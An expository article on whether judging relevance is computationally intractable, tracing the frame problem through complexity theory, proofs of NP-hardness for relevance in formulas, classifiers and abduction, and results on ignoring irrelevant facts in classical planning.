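# The computational intractability of judging relevance, and whether heuristics escape it

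## The problem of deciding what is relevant, and what makes a problem intractable

Relevance determination is the task of deciding which facts, beliefs or variables can affect the answer to a given question or the success of a given plan. All planning requires it. A person packing for a trip considers the weather forecast and ignores the boiling point of lead, usually without noticing that they have ignored anything. Since the late 1960s, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued over how a mind or a machine could determine relevance, mostly under the name of the frame problem.

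Computer scientists have since proved that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, several exact versions of the task are intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in a feasible amount of time. People still manage the task, and the usual explanation is that they rely on heuristics, fast procedures that often give a good answer but don't guarantee one for every input. Critics reply that a heuristic for relevance must determine what is relevant before it can start.

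### The frame problem

The name "frame problem" comes from logic. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to write formulae from which a machine could prove that a course of action would work. In one test case, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. The proof failed because nothing in the formulae ruled out that the telephone vanished while the person looked up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m changeable properties they might need n × m such statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties could require 100,000 formulae, nearly all of them about things that stay the same. In a later abstract, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defined the problem as giving rules for the effects of actions without having to state everything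 that does not change.

Murray Shanahan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, judges the problem in this narrow, technical sense "more-or-less solved". The obvious remedy is a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion, whereas a default conclusion must be withdrawn when there is an exception. Researchers therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. But if someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred, the default rule supports both the gun staying loaded and Fred staying alive. Both cannot be true, and early versions of the logic provided no way to choose between them. Logicians later found ways round this problem.

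Philosophers took a bigger problem from the episode. Daniel Dennett introduced it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about robots. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too and comes along. The designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 finishes proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. R2D1 is still outside the door, adding to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

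R2D1 fails because a filter that has to inspect every item saves no time. A planner needs to be, in Dennett's words, "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and it has to choose what to ignore without going through all of it. Better knowledge of the world would not help. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the exact probability of every effect of every action. The robot would then have the information that the bomb will almost certainly stay on the wagon when the wagon moves, but it would still have to find that information in time.

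The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that a designer could mark off the relevant beliefs beforehand, because what a belief bears on depends on what else the agent believes. In *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, Chow (2013) gives the example of a football game whose result seems to have nothing to do with whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, until one recalls that the friend's team was playing and that the friend drinks too much whenever it wins. These beliefs matter only in combination, so a search that looked at beliefs one at a time could miss all of them. Searching through combinations is a much bigger task, because 100 beliefs form about 10³⁰ different groups.

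Clark Glymour stated the problem briefly in 1987: given a great deal of stuff, and a task that needs some of it, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?" Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017) start from this question in *The Causal Frame Problem*, but they warn against reading it as a two-step recipe in which the reasoner collects everything relevant before beginning to think. The relevant part may be enormous, or even infinite, in which case a reasoner with limited time would never begin to think. Such a reasoner must be able to stop after consulting a fraction of what is relevant.

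Chow separates a computational demand, that the agent keep the amount of information it considers small enough to handle, from an epistemological one, that this information be, for the most part, the right information. A robot that consulted ten beliefs picked at random would meet the computational demand but would be useless. Shanahan went further in an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He held that the root of the philosophical puzzle is how a robot could ever be sure that it had thought its action through far enough to have missed nothing important, not how much computation this takes.

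The quantity of information is also less of an obstacle than it looks. Shanahan's example in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is a web search for "banana" and "mandolin". With a good index, it is easy to find every page containing both words among several billion in a fraction of a second. But the user has to decide beforehand that bananas and mandolins are relevant, and an index doesn't help with that. Whether that decision is hard, and in what sense, is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem.

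### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question and an instance is one case of it. For example, "Is this set of beliefs consistent?" is a problem, and a specific list of forty beliefs is an instance. Only problems are hard or easy in the technical sense, because a program can solve any single instance by storing its answer. Hardness describes how the work grows across a problem's infinitely many instances as the input size, written n, increases. Standard hardness theorems concern the worst case, meaning the most difficult inputs of each size.

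The most important distinction is between work that grows as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and work that grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. The table gives the number of steps for three input sizes and the running time on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 (under a microsecond) | 2,500 (2.5 microseconds) | 10,000 (10 microseconds) |
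| n³ | 1,000 (1 microsecond) | 125,000 (0.13 milliseconds) | 1,000,000 (1 millisecond) |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 (1 microsecond) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ (13 days) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ (40 trillion years) |

At n = 10 the exponential method looks no worse than the cubic one, so small demonstrations can mislead. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. This convention has odd cases, such as an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. But most polynomial algorithms in use have small exponents, and a problem's classification does not depend on the make of the computer.

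### A calculation with 138 beliefs

Cherniak, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, applied this way of thinking to human reason in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Philosophers had often assumed that a rational agent keeps its beliefs consistent. The textbook way to check is a truth table, in which each line assigns true or false to every basic proposition and the lines together cover all possible assignments. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true on at least one line. Each new independent proposition doubles the number of lines, so n propositions require 2ⁿ lines.

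Cherniak then imagined the fastest computer that physics might allow, one that checks a line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He concluded that even in twenty billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe, it could not finish checking a system of only 138 logically independent propositions.

Cherniak's figure of 138 propositions is correct to within one. A proton is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, and light covers that distance in 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the machine could check about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ lines. That is enough for a table of 136 propositions, which has 8.7 × 10⁴⁰ lines, but not for one of 137, which has 1.7 × 10⁴¹. Rounding the proton's diameter to 10⁻¹⁵ metres gives exactly 138, which is probably what Cherniak did. With the present estimate for the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, the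 machine already fails at 136. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more propositions.

This result shows how slow truth tables are, but not how hard it is to check beliefs for consistency, because there might be a better method. The proton-speed computer could not finish putting 100 names in alphabetical order by trying every possible arrangement, since there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ of them, yet any competent sorting program does the job in about 600 comparisons. We therefore cannot distinguish a problem like sorting from one that really is hard by counting the steps of one procedure. This also applies to the 10³⁰ groups of beliefs in the football example. Showing that a problem is intractable requires a theorem that rules out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

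### P, NP and the classes beyond

Such theorems sort problems into classes. The basic classes contain yes-or-no questions. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, such as whether a railway network connects two stations.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. It includes the problem of deciding whether beliefs are consistent, which computer scientists call satisfiability. If the beliefs are consistent, a single line of the truth table proves it, and a program can check that line quickly even when checking the full table would take longer than the age of the universe. Finding the line may take much longer than checking it. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can work out the answer quickly doesn't need evidence. Whether some problems in NP lie outside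 P is an open question. The conjecture that some do is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

The class co-NP is like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has evidence that a program can check quickly. For example, one line of the truth table on which all the beliefs in a set are true and a conclusion is false proves that the beliefs do not entail the conclusion. A "yes" is a claim about every line, and nobody knows a form of evidence for it that is always short. Claims that something makes no difference tend to follow the same pattern. One case in which a fact changes the answer refutes the claim that the fact is irrelevant, but confirming the claim means covering all cases.

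Computer scientists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, deciding whether a set of beliefs is inconsistent reduces to deciding whether it entails a given sentence, because a set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when it entails a contradiction such as "it is raining and it is not raining". A fast method for entailment would therefore give a fast method for inconsistency, so if inconsistency is hard, entailment is at least as hard.

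To prove that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into it. Translating the new problem into a hard one is not enough, because easy problems can be translated this way too. For example, a programmer can translate the question of whether a list is in alphabetical order into a question about entailment, even though alphabetical order is easy to check.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete. He showed that a logical formula can describe the run of any program that checks evidence in polynomial time, and that the formula is satisfiable exactly when some evidence passes the check. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Cherniak's calculation needs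 this result because it covers only the truth table, whereas Cook's theorem implies that no method of checking consistency is fast in every case, provided that P does not equal NP. The theorem also makes later proofs easier, since a single reduction from satisfiability is enough to show that another problem is NP-hard.

Some questions about plans appear to be harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and co-NP, because a program can work through a truth table one line at a time and reuse the same memory for each. It also contains problems for which the natural evidence is too long to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules are short, but a stack of n discs takes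 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 discs. Hanoi's solution follows a simple pattern, so it is easy to predict. Planning tasks in general need not have such a pattern, and a program could not quickly check a plan of that length. The hardest problems in PSPACE, those to which every other problem in the class reduces, are called PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that they lie outside NP.

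## The proof that judging relevance is NP-hard, and harder versions of the question

If P differs from NP, no fast method can decide for every formula whether it is satisfiable. Kwisthout (2012) used this in *Relevancy in Problem Solving* to prove that judging relevance is also intractable. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the difficulty is in stating the question precisely enough to prove something about it.

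Kwisthout objects that complexity theorists start analysing a problem only after someone has decided which information is relevant. When they ask how hard it is to find the shortest route to a hotel, they begin with a graph whose points stand for crossings and whose lines have lengths. Whoever drew the graph had already decided that distances matter and the colour of the hotel's roof does not. Kwisthout calls this step abstraction and wants to count it as part of the work of solving the problem.

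Judging what is relevant is sometimes most of the work of solving a problem. In the 18th century people asked Leonhard Euler whether a walker in Königsberg could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once and end up back at the start. Euler saw that the only relevant facts were which pieces of land each bridge joined, and from these he proved that no such walk exists. Keeping track of the distances between the bridges would have made the problem clumsier, and treating two bridges between the same pieces of land as one would have risked a wrong answer.

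### The world as a space of dimensions

Kwisthout describes the world by a huge number of dimensions, one for each property that could vary. A point in this space gives a value to every dimension, so it represents a complete state of the universe at one moment. Suppose someone is standing in front of King's Cross station in London and wants to be on Trafalgar Square. The dimensions include the distance to the nearest underground station, the weather in Uganda, and the amount of radiation arriving from the Pleiades. The starting state is a single point, while the goal is a region containing many points, because it doesn't matter which bus is driving past when the traveller reaches the square.

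Abstraction is then the problem of finding the smallest subset M of the set N of all dimensions such that the values on M alone determine whether a state lies in the goal region. Kwisthout assumes that at least one state satisfies the goal and that the agent can observe every dimension, so the difficulty does not come from missing information.

This formal definition is narrower than his informal description. Although he clearly means M to include everything the traveller's plan depends on, a strike on the underground would fall outside M because it changes how to get to Trafalgar Square but not what counts as being there. A definition that covered the strike would have to mention actions, as definitions in the theory of planning do, but the hardness proof needs only the narrower question.

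### When a variable is relevant

If every dimension has just two values, each dimension can be treated as a true-or-false variable, and a logical formula over these variables can describe the goal region. A variable is relevant if, for at least one setting of the other variables, changing it changes the formula's result.

A variable can occur in a formula without being relevant. For example, a is irrelevant in the formula (a or b) and (not a or b) and c. The table gives the result for every setting of b and c, once with a false and once with a true.

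| b | c | Result if a is false | Result if a is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| true | true | true | true |

The last two columns agree in every row, so a is irrelevant even though it occurs twice. If a is true, the second bracket requires b, and if a is false, the first bracket does, so the formula is equivalent to "b and c". Both b and c are relevant because each decides the result when the other is true. Checking three variables by hand takes a minute, but with a hundred variables the table would have 2⁹⁹ rows.

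The smallest sufficient set M consists of exactly the relevant variables. M can omit the irrelevant ones because changing them, one after another, never changes the result. It must include every relevant variable because, in at least one case, changing that variable alone changes the result. A program that found M quickly could therefore quickly tell whether any given variable is relevant by checking whether it is in M. So abstraction, which requires finding M, is at least as hard as judging the relevance of a single variable.

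### The proof

Kwisthout proves that deciding whether a variable is relevant is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is irrelevant is co-NP-complete. The relevance problem is in NP because every "yes" answer can be proved with two settings of the variables that differ only in the one in question, where one setting makes the formula true and the other makes it false. A program can check such a pair quickly.

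To prove hardness, he reduces satisfiability to relevance. Given any formula F, he picks a variable x that does not occur in F and forms the formula "F and x".

If F is satisfiable, some setting of its variables makes F true. Under that setting, "F and x" has the same truth value as x, so x is relevant. If F is not satisfiable, "F and x" is false under every setting, so changing x never makes a difference and x is irrelevant.

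Thus x is relevant exactly when F is satisfiable. A program can quickly append "and x" to a formula, so a fast test for relevance would give a fast test for satisfiability, and by Cook's theorem P would equal NP.

The same thing happens in ordinary plans. Let x be whether a boat has fuel, and let F be everything else a crossing requires, including any conflicts between those requirements. If the other requirements cannot all be met at once, the fuel makes no difference. Finding out whether the fuel matters therefore requires finding out whether the rest of the plan could work.

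The proof does not quite fit the framework. Kwisthout assumes that some state satisfies the goal, but if F is not satisfiable, no state satisfies the goal "F and x". The proof therefore leaves open the possibility that relevance is easy to judge when goals are achievable. Adding a second fresh variable y rules this out. The formula "(F and x) or y" is always satisfiable, since setting y to true is enough. The value of x can matter only when y is false and F is true, so x is again relevant exactly when F is satisfiable.

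The same construction settles a question on which Kwisthout had no formal result in 2012, whether a fast method could find a set close to the smallest in size. Replace x by a thousand fresh variables joined by "and". If F is not satisfiable, y alone decides the result and M has one member. If F is satisfiable, the thousand new variables and y are all relevant, so M has 1,001 members. A method that always returned a sufficient set at most a thousand times the smallest size would distinguish the two cases and so decide satisfiability. The same argument works for larger factors if more fresh variables are used.

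The proof uses only true-or-false variables, so judging relevance is NP-hard even when each dimension has only two values. Simplifying the problem by recording less detail therefore doesn't stop it from being NP-hard, even if every distance is recorded as just "near" or "far".

### Whether a hypothesis belongs to any explanation

A doctor or a detective often asks the more specific question of whether a certain suspicion could be part of the explanation of what happened. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied this question in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (1995). Abduction is the step from an observation to something that would explain it. They start from background beliefs, a list of hypotheses and an observation. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the background beliefs and, together with them, entails the observation. In one version of their question,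 a hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation with no superfluous members.

Suppose the lawn is wet, and we believe that rain wets the lawn and that the sprinkler wets it if the tap is open. "It rained" is one explanation, and "the sprinkler was on and the tap was open" is another. The hypothesis that the tap was open is relevant, although it explains nothing by itself. The hypothesis that the neighbours are on holiday is irrelevant, because any explanation that included it would work just as well without it.

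A program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" to Kwisthout's question. In Eiter and Gottlob's version, the natural evidence is the explanation itself, and checking it means checking an entailment, which is a claim about every line of a truth table. Eiter and Gottlob proved that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a program could check quickly if it had an oracle for NP, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in NP in a single step. Σ₂ᴾ includes both NP and co-NP, and most experts believe that it is larger than either. In practice, even an excellent program for satisfiability would solve only part of the problem, because it could check one explanation, but n hypotheses give 2ⁿ sets to choose from.

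The question also applies to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies explanations of a classifier's output for a single input. An explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee this output whatever values the other features have, and removing any feature from the set breaks the guarantee. Deciding whether a feature occurs in at least one such explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for classifiers that answer "yes" whenever an input meets at least one condition on a list.

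Judging relevance is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which switching a feature on can never turn a "yes" into a "no". The proof again uses a fresh variable. It removes negation from a formula by replacing every "not v" with a new feature v′. The classifier answers "yes" if some v and its partner v′ are both on, or if a fresh feature x is on and the rewritten formula is true. The input to be explained has every feature on, so each pair of partners is enough to explain the "yes". The feature x occurs in an explanation only if some selection of features makes the rewritten formula true without including both members of any pair. Such a selection corresponds to a satisfying assignment of the original formula.

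### Features that nearly settle the answer

All these explanations must guarantee the output without exception. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that this is too strict for image classifiers. An attacker can often change the output by altering a small patch of the picture, so the pixels that guarantee the output "cat" must cover much of the picture, even when the cat is small.

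Their version allows exceptions. A chosen set of features keeps its actual values, and all the other features get random values, with every combination equally likely. The set is δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ. The problem is to decide whether there is a δ-relevant set with at most k members.

One of their examples is a classifier that answers "yes" if a string of eight binary digits contains three zeros in a row. Given the string 01000010, it answers "yes". If all eight digits are random, it answers "yes" 42 per cent of the time. Fixing the third digit at zero raises this to 59 per cent, fixing the third and fourth raises it to 78 per cent, and fixing the third, fourth and fifth makes the answer certain. Certainty therefore requires three digits, but two are enough for δ = 0.75 and one for δ = 0.5. The smallest set need not be unique, since fixing the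 fourth, fifth and sixth digits at zero would also guarantee the answer.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for every δ strictly between 0 and 1 the problem is complete for the class NPᴾᴾ. PP is the class of questions about whether most cases come out "yes". Just checking whether one set is δ-relevant is as hard as any problem in PP, because it means comparing a share of up to 2ᵈ cases with a threshold, where d is the number of features. The full problem also requires searching among sets. Theorists assume that NPᴾᴾ is significantly harder than NP or PP, according to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019). NPᴾᴾ also contains Σ₂ᴾ. Tolerating exceptions therefore makes the exact question harder, because one has to count the exceptions instead of just ruling them out.

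But hardly anyone needs the exact probability. It is usually enough to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short of it by some margin γ, and a program can do this by sampling. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), an earlier version of the work, shows that (2 ln 3)/γ² random inputs give the right answer for a set with probability at least 2/3. For a margin of 0.1, that is 220 inputs, however many features the classifier has. Repeating the test can make errors as rare as needed.

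Sampling makes it feasible to check a set, but finding a small one is still hard. The second main theorem shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within a factor of d¹⁻ᵅ of the size of the smallest δ-relevant set, for any α between 0 and 1, even with the margin γ. Returning all d features is never wrong by more than a factor of d, so the theorem rules out any guarantee much better than that.

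The proof works by making the smallest set either small or enormous. It starts with a formula F, which in this example has 100 variables, with δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. It then constructs a classifier that outputs "yes" if F is true or if every feature in a separate block of, say, a million features is on. Ten features represent each variable of F, and the variable counts as true only if all ten are on. In the input to explain, every feature is on, so the output is "yes".

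If F is satisfiable, it is enough to fix at "on" the features that stand for the true variables in a satisfying assignment and leave the rest random. This takes at most 1,000 features. Ten random features are all on only once in 1,024 times, so the remaining variables nearly always come out false, and the output is "yes" at least 90 per cent of the time. If F is not satisfiable, only the block can produce a "yes", and leaving even one of its features random cuts the probability to a half, so the smallest sufficient set has a million features. A method that always came within a factor of 900 of the smallest size would therefore decide whether F is satisfiable.

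Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. People routinely solve many optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general, and the researchers built a heuristic that was better than widely used methods at finding small relevant sets in several image classification tasks. The heuristic has no guarantee, and the theorem implies that getting one would require restricting the problem.

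### Simpler classifiers and averages over inputs

Judging relevance is hard even for classifiers that are easy to read, such as decision trees, which apply one test to the input after another until they reach a classification. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a tree's output is NP-hard, according to the survey of earlier results in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). The same problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for neural networks. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that, if the guarantee may have exceptions, the size of the smallest set is as hard to approximate for trees as for the classifiers of Wäldchen and colleagues. The proof relies on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

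An agent could settle for any set without superfluous members, even if a smaller set exists. This is easy if the set has to guarantee the output of a tree. The agent starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds.

With probabilities the procedure can stop too early, because holding a feature at its actual value sometimes makes the output less likely. In the string 01000010, for example, holding the second digit at one and leaving the rest random lowers the chance of three zeros in a row from 42 to 31 per cent. So a set from which no single feature can be removed may still contain two that can be removed together. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives polynomial-time methods, for decision trees and some other restricted classifiers, that find sets from which no single feature can be removed. Finding a set from which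 no group of features of any size can be removed is NP-hard even for decision trees.

Bassan and colleagues found that this obstacle disappears when the question is about the average over all inputs. They ask how often, on average, the output stays the same when one holds some features fixed and randomises the others. Holding one more feature never lowers this average. In the eight-digit example, holding the second digit raises average agreement from 51 to 54 per cent, although it lowers agreement for the string 01000010. Dropping features one at a time therefore works, and it takes polynomial time for decision trees. If the average is over a fixed dataset, it takes polynomial time for any classifier, including neural networks, and there are also fast methods for finding a set of features within a constant factor of the smallest.

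An agent making a decision faces the harder version, because it needs to know which facts matter in the present case. The average version is closer to asking which facts are worth watching in general, which a designer could settle in advance. Machine-learning researchers call this problem feature selection.

### Relevance among explicit beliefs

An agent with the beliefs "a or b" and "not a or b" is committed to b, whether or not it has noticed. Logicians call b an implicit belief, in contrast to the explicit beliefs that the agent is aware of. Sedlár and Vigiani summarise Hector Levesque's well-known model of the difference. Something is an implicit belief if it holds in every possible world that fits the explicit beliefs. For explicit belief, Levesque used descriptions of the world that may be incomplete or contradictory. In a description in which a is both true and false, "a or b" and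 "not a or b" both hold even if b is not true. An agent can therefore believe both explicitly without explicitly believing b.

The distinction affects how hard relevance is. In *A Logical Account of Relevance*, Lakemeyer (1995) used prime implicates, the shortest either-or statements that follow from a set of beliefs, to define when a sentence is relevant to a set of propositions and when one set is relevant to another given a background theory. The prime implicates of (a or b) and (not a or b) and c are just b and c. The variable a occurs in neither, which is another way to see that it is irrelevant. But computing prime implicates means working out implicit beliefs, and a modest set of beliefs can have exponentially many prime implicates. In 1997 he extended the account to explicit beliefs, where most of the relevance questions become tractable.

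The faster method is less accurate. An agent that uses only its explicit beliefs does not notice that two of them jointly settle b, so it keeps treating a as relevant. That mistake only wastes some attention. It is worse to treat something relevant as irrelevant, as in Chow's football example. The result of the game bears on the beer only through a conclusion that the agent has to draw from several beliefs together, and explicit belief in Levesque's sense does not include that conclusion. Relevance is easy to judge here largely because the agent has not done the reasoning that would reveal the connection.

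### Possible relevance and degrees of relevance

Under Kwisthout's definition, a variable is relevant if it matters in even one possible case, however far-fetched. A burst of radiation from space could in principle knock out London's power supply, so if M covered the journey as well as the destination, such radiation would be relevant to every trip on the underground. By this standard, so many variables are relevant that M would be useless as a list of things to think about. Bassan and colleagues observe the same problem with classifiers, where a set of features that has to settle the output for every possible input often includes nearly all the features.

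In everyday use, relevance comes in degrees. A rail strike is more relevant to the trip than a burst of radiation because it is far more likely to make a difference. The NP-hardness might therefore be an artefact of defining relevance as all-or-nothing.

The results on δ-relevant sets count against that suspicion but do not rule it out entirely. Replacing "in some case" with "in what share of cases" makes the exact problem harder. But the theorems give every combination of the other features equal weight, while in practice most combinations of values on Kwisthout's dimensions never occur, and an experienced agent knows roughly which ones do. The theorems therefore do not establish that relevance is hard to judge under the probabilities an agent actually encounters.

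Kwisthout introduced a graded measure called expected relevancy. Each dimension gets a number from 0 (absolutely irrelevant) to 1 (absolutely relevant). The number is the problem-solver's estimate, which depends on prior knowledge, heuristics, and new information such as a hint or a string of failures. It is low if the problem-solver thinks variation along the dimension is unlikely to affect the outcome. Kwisthout suggests that people include only the dimensions with a high number, but he does not claim that they consciously compute these numbers.

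He uses this to explain why some problems are easy to abstract and others are not. Finding the way to a hotel is easy because few dimensions have a high expected relevancy. His example of a hard problem is "make X love me", where everything may seem to matter, or the problem-solver may have no idea what does. The NP-hardness theorem cannot explain this contrast because it is about a general question, not single instances.

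Expected relevancy also accounts for some typical mistakes. In one version of the nine-dot puzzle, the task is to connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with three connected straight lines. This is possible only if the lines can cross the dots off-centre, at a slight slant, instead of going through their centres. People who have learned that a mathematical point has no size give the size of the dots a low expected relevancy and never consider it, so a novice may do better than they do.

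Kwisthout takes a more extreme case from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who asked people whether dominoes could cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. Dominoes can't cover it because each one covers a square of each colour, and removing opposite corners, which have the same colour, leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the problem and filled more than 60 pages of a notebook. The student tried many mathematical invariants but never treated colour as relevant.

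The account does not explain how the agent estimates the expected relevancy of each dimension. An agent that calculated this value for every dimension would have to consider them all, like Dennett's robot R2D1 adding to its list of things to ignore. Kwisthout concedes in a footnote that computing a value for every possible dimension "would lead to a frame problem 'in disguise'". He does not propose doing so, and he leaves to others the question of how people arrive at their estimates.

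## Which facts a planner may ignore

Kwisthout's formal definition of relevance leaves out actions. Classical planning, a branch of AI research, describes both facts and actions in full, so researchers have been able to prove how hard it is to tell which of them a planner may ignore.

### A delivery task

Suppose a van and 21 parcels are at a depot, and parcel 1 has to go to an office. The van can be at the depot or at the office, and each parcel can be at the depot, in the van or at the office. That makes 2 + 3 × 21 = 65 facts, each true or false at any moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

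| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the office | Van at depot | Van at office | Van at depot |
| Load a parcel at the depot | Van at depot, parcel at depot | Parcel in van | Parcel at depot |
| Unload a parcel at the office | Van at office, parcel in van | Parcel at office | Parcel in van |

Three more actions do the same in reverse. The planner is given the starting state, and only its actions can change that state. The shortest plan is to load parcel 1, drive to the office and unload it. The other 20 parcels don't affect this plan, but each can be in three places, so the task has about 21 billion possible states.

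*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a task of this kind has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete. A plan never needs to pass through the same state twice, so with n facts it needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A program can check for such a plan in a polynomial amount of memory by trying every state as a possible halfway point and testing each half in the same way. With 65 facts, it halves the plan at most 65 times and stores only a few states at each level, although it may run for longer than the age of the universe. To prove hardness, Bylander turned each possible step of a computer with limited memory into an action, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes".

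He also looked for restrictions on the actions that would make the question easier.

| Restriction on every action | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| At most two preconditions, neither requiring a fact to be false, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Only one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only make facts true | NP-complete |
| Effects only make facts true, and no precondition requires a fact to be false | Polynomial |
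| Only one effect, and no precondition requires a fact to be false | Polynomial |
| Only one precondition, with a fixed number of goals | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial |

If effects only make facts true, a plan needs at most one step per fact, because no fact has to be made true twice. The task can still be hard, since a newly true fact may block an action that requires it to be false. Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planning that works on any task without special knowledge of it. The delivery actions meet the restriction in the first row of the table, under which the general problem is still PSPACE-complete, so counting preconditions and effects doesn't explain why the delivery task is easy.

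### Testing whether a plan could do without something

In *Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation*, Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler (1997) studied how hard it is to recognise what a planner could ignore. They call a fact or action solution-irrelevant if removing it does not affect whether the task has a plan, and completely irrelevant if no plan that solves the task could include it. Loading parcel 2 is solution-irrelevant but not completely irrelevant, because a wasteful plan could include it. Deciding either kind of irrelevance is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself.

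The proof for solution irrelevance works like Kwisthout's proof for formulas. It adds to the task something that every plan must use, so the addition is relevant exactly when the original task has a plan.

Even a planner that correctly judged the relevance of each fact individually would not know which facts it could delete together. If two vans are at the depot, each is solution-irrelevant because the other can do the job, but removing both would leave the planner with no plan.

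Graphplan was the fastest planner of its time, but it wasted effort on irrelevant details, so Nebel and colleagues wanted a filter to remove them. Graphplan could already discard facts that no chain of actions connects to the goal. This check is quick and safe but rarely removes much. In one of their test tasks, a robot has to stack white blocks, which must still be white at the end, and it can paint any block it holds. Painting is pointless, but the goal includes the blocks' colour, so a chain of actions connects paint to the goal and the check can't discard the facts about paint.

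Their filter therefore uses a heuristic. It works backwards from each goal to the actions that could produce it, then to the preconditions of those actions, and so on until it reaches facts that are true at the start. It ignores that actions can also make facts false, which turns the task into one of Bylander's easy cases. It tracks which sets of starting facts would be enough to reach the goal and selects the smallest it finds. Finding the smallest possible set is itself NP-hard, so the filter stores only the ten smallest sets it has found at each point.

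One test was a route-finding task on a grid called the Manhattan world. Without the filter, Graphplan ran out of memory after 24 hours on a machine with a gigabyte of RAM. The filter reduced the task in 14 seconds, and Graphplan then found a 40-step plan in another 12. On a large block-stacking task, the filter cut the time from 319 seconds to 26.

The filter's strictest setting, which keeps only the actions needed for one smallest set of facts, worked on 55 per cent of the standard examples. Keeping the actions for all the smallest sets raised this to 86 per cent. In some rocket tasks the filter removed a rocket that the plan needed. In route-finding tasks it often kept only one direction of a road, because the description listed the two directions as separate facts and the filter had used only one when working backwards. Other transport tasks were still solvable after it removed spare vehicles,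 but the plans were longer.

These mistakes often waste little time. In one rocket task, the strictest setting failed after 0.2 seconds and a milder one led to a plan in 0.4 seconds, compared with 107 seconds without the filter. Nebel and colleagues recommend starting with the strictest setting, loosening it after each failure, and running the planner on the full task as a last resort. Given enough time, this combined method finds a plan whenever the planner alone would.

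### Pruning that never loses a plan

*Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that removes only what is provably irrelevant and always preserves a shortest plan. The method starts with the goal facts that do not yet hold and finds every action that could change them. It then treats the preconditions of those actions as relevant too, and repeats the step until it finds nothing new. It leaves out a precondition that holds at the start if none of the actions it has kept could make it false.

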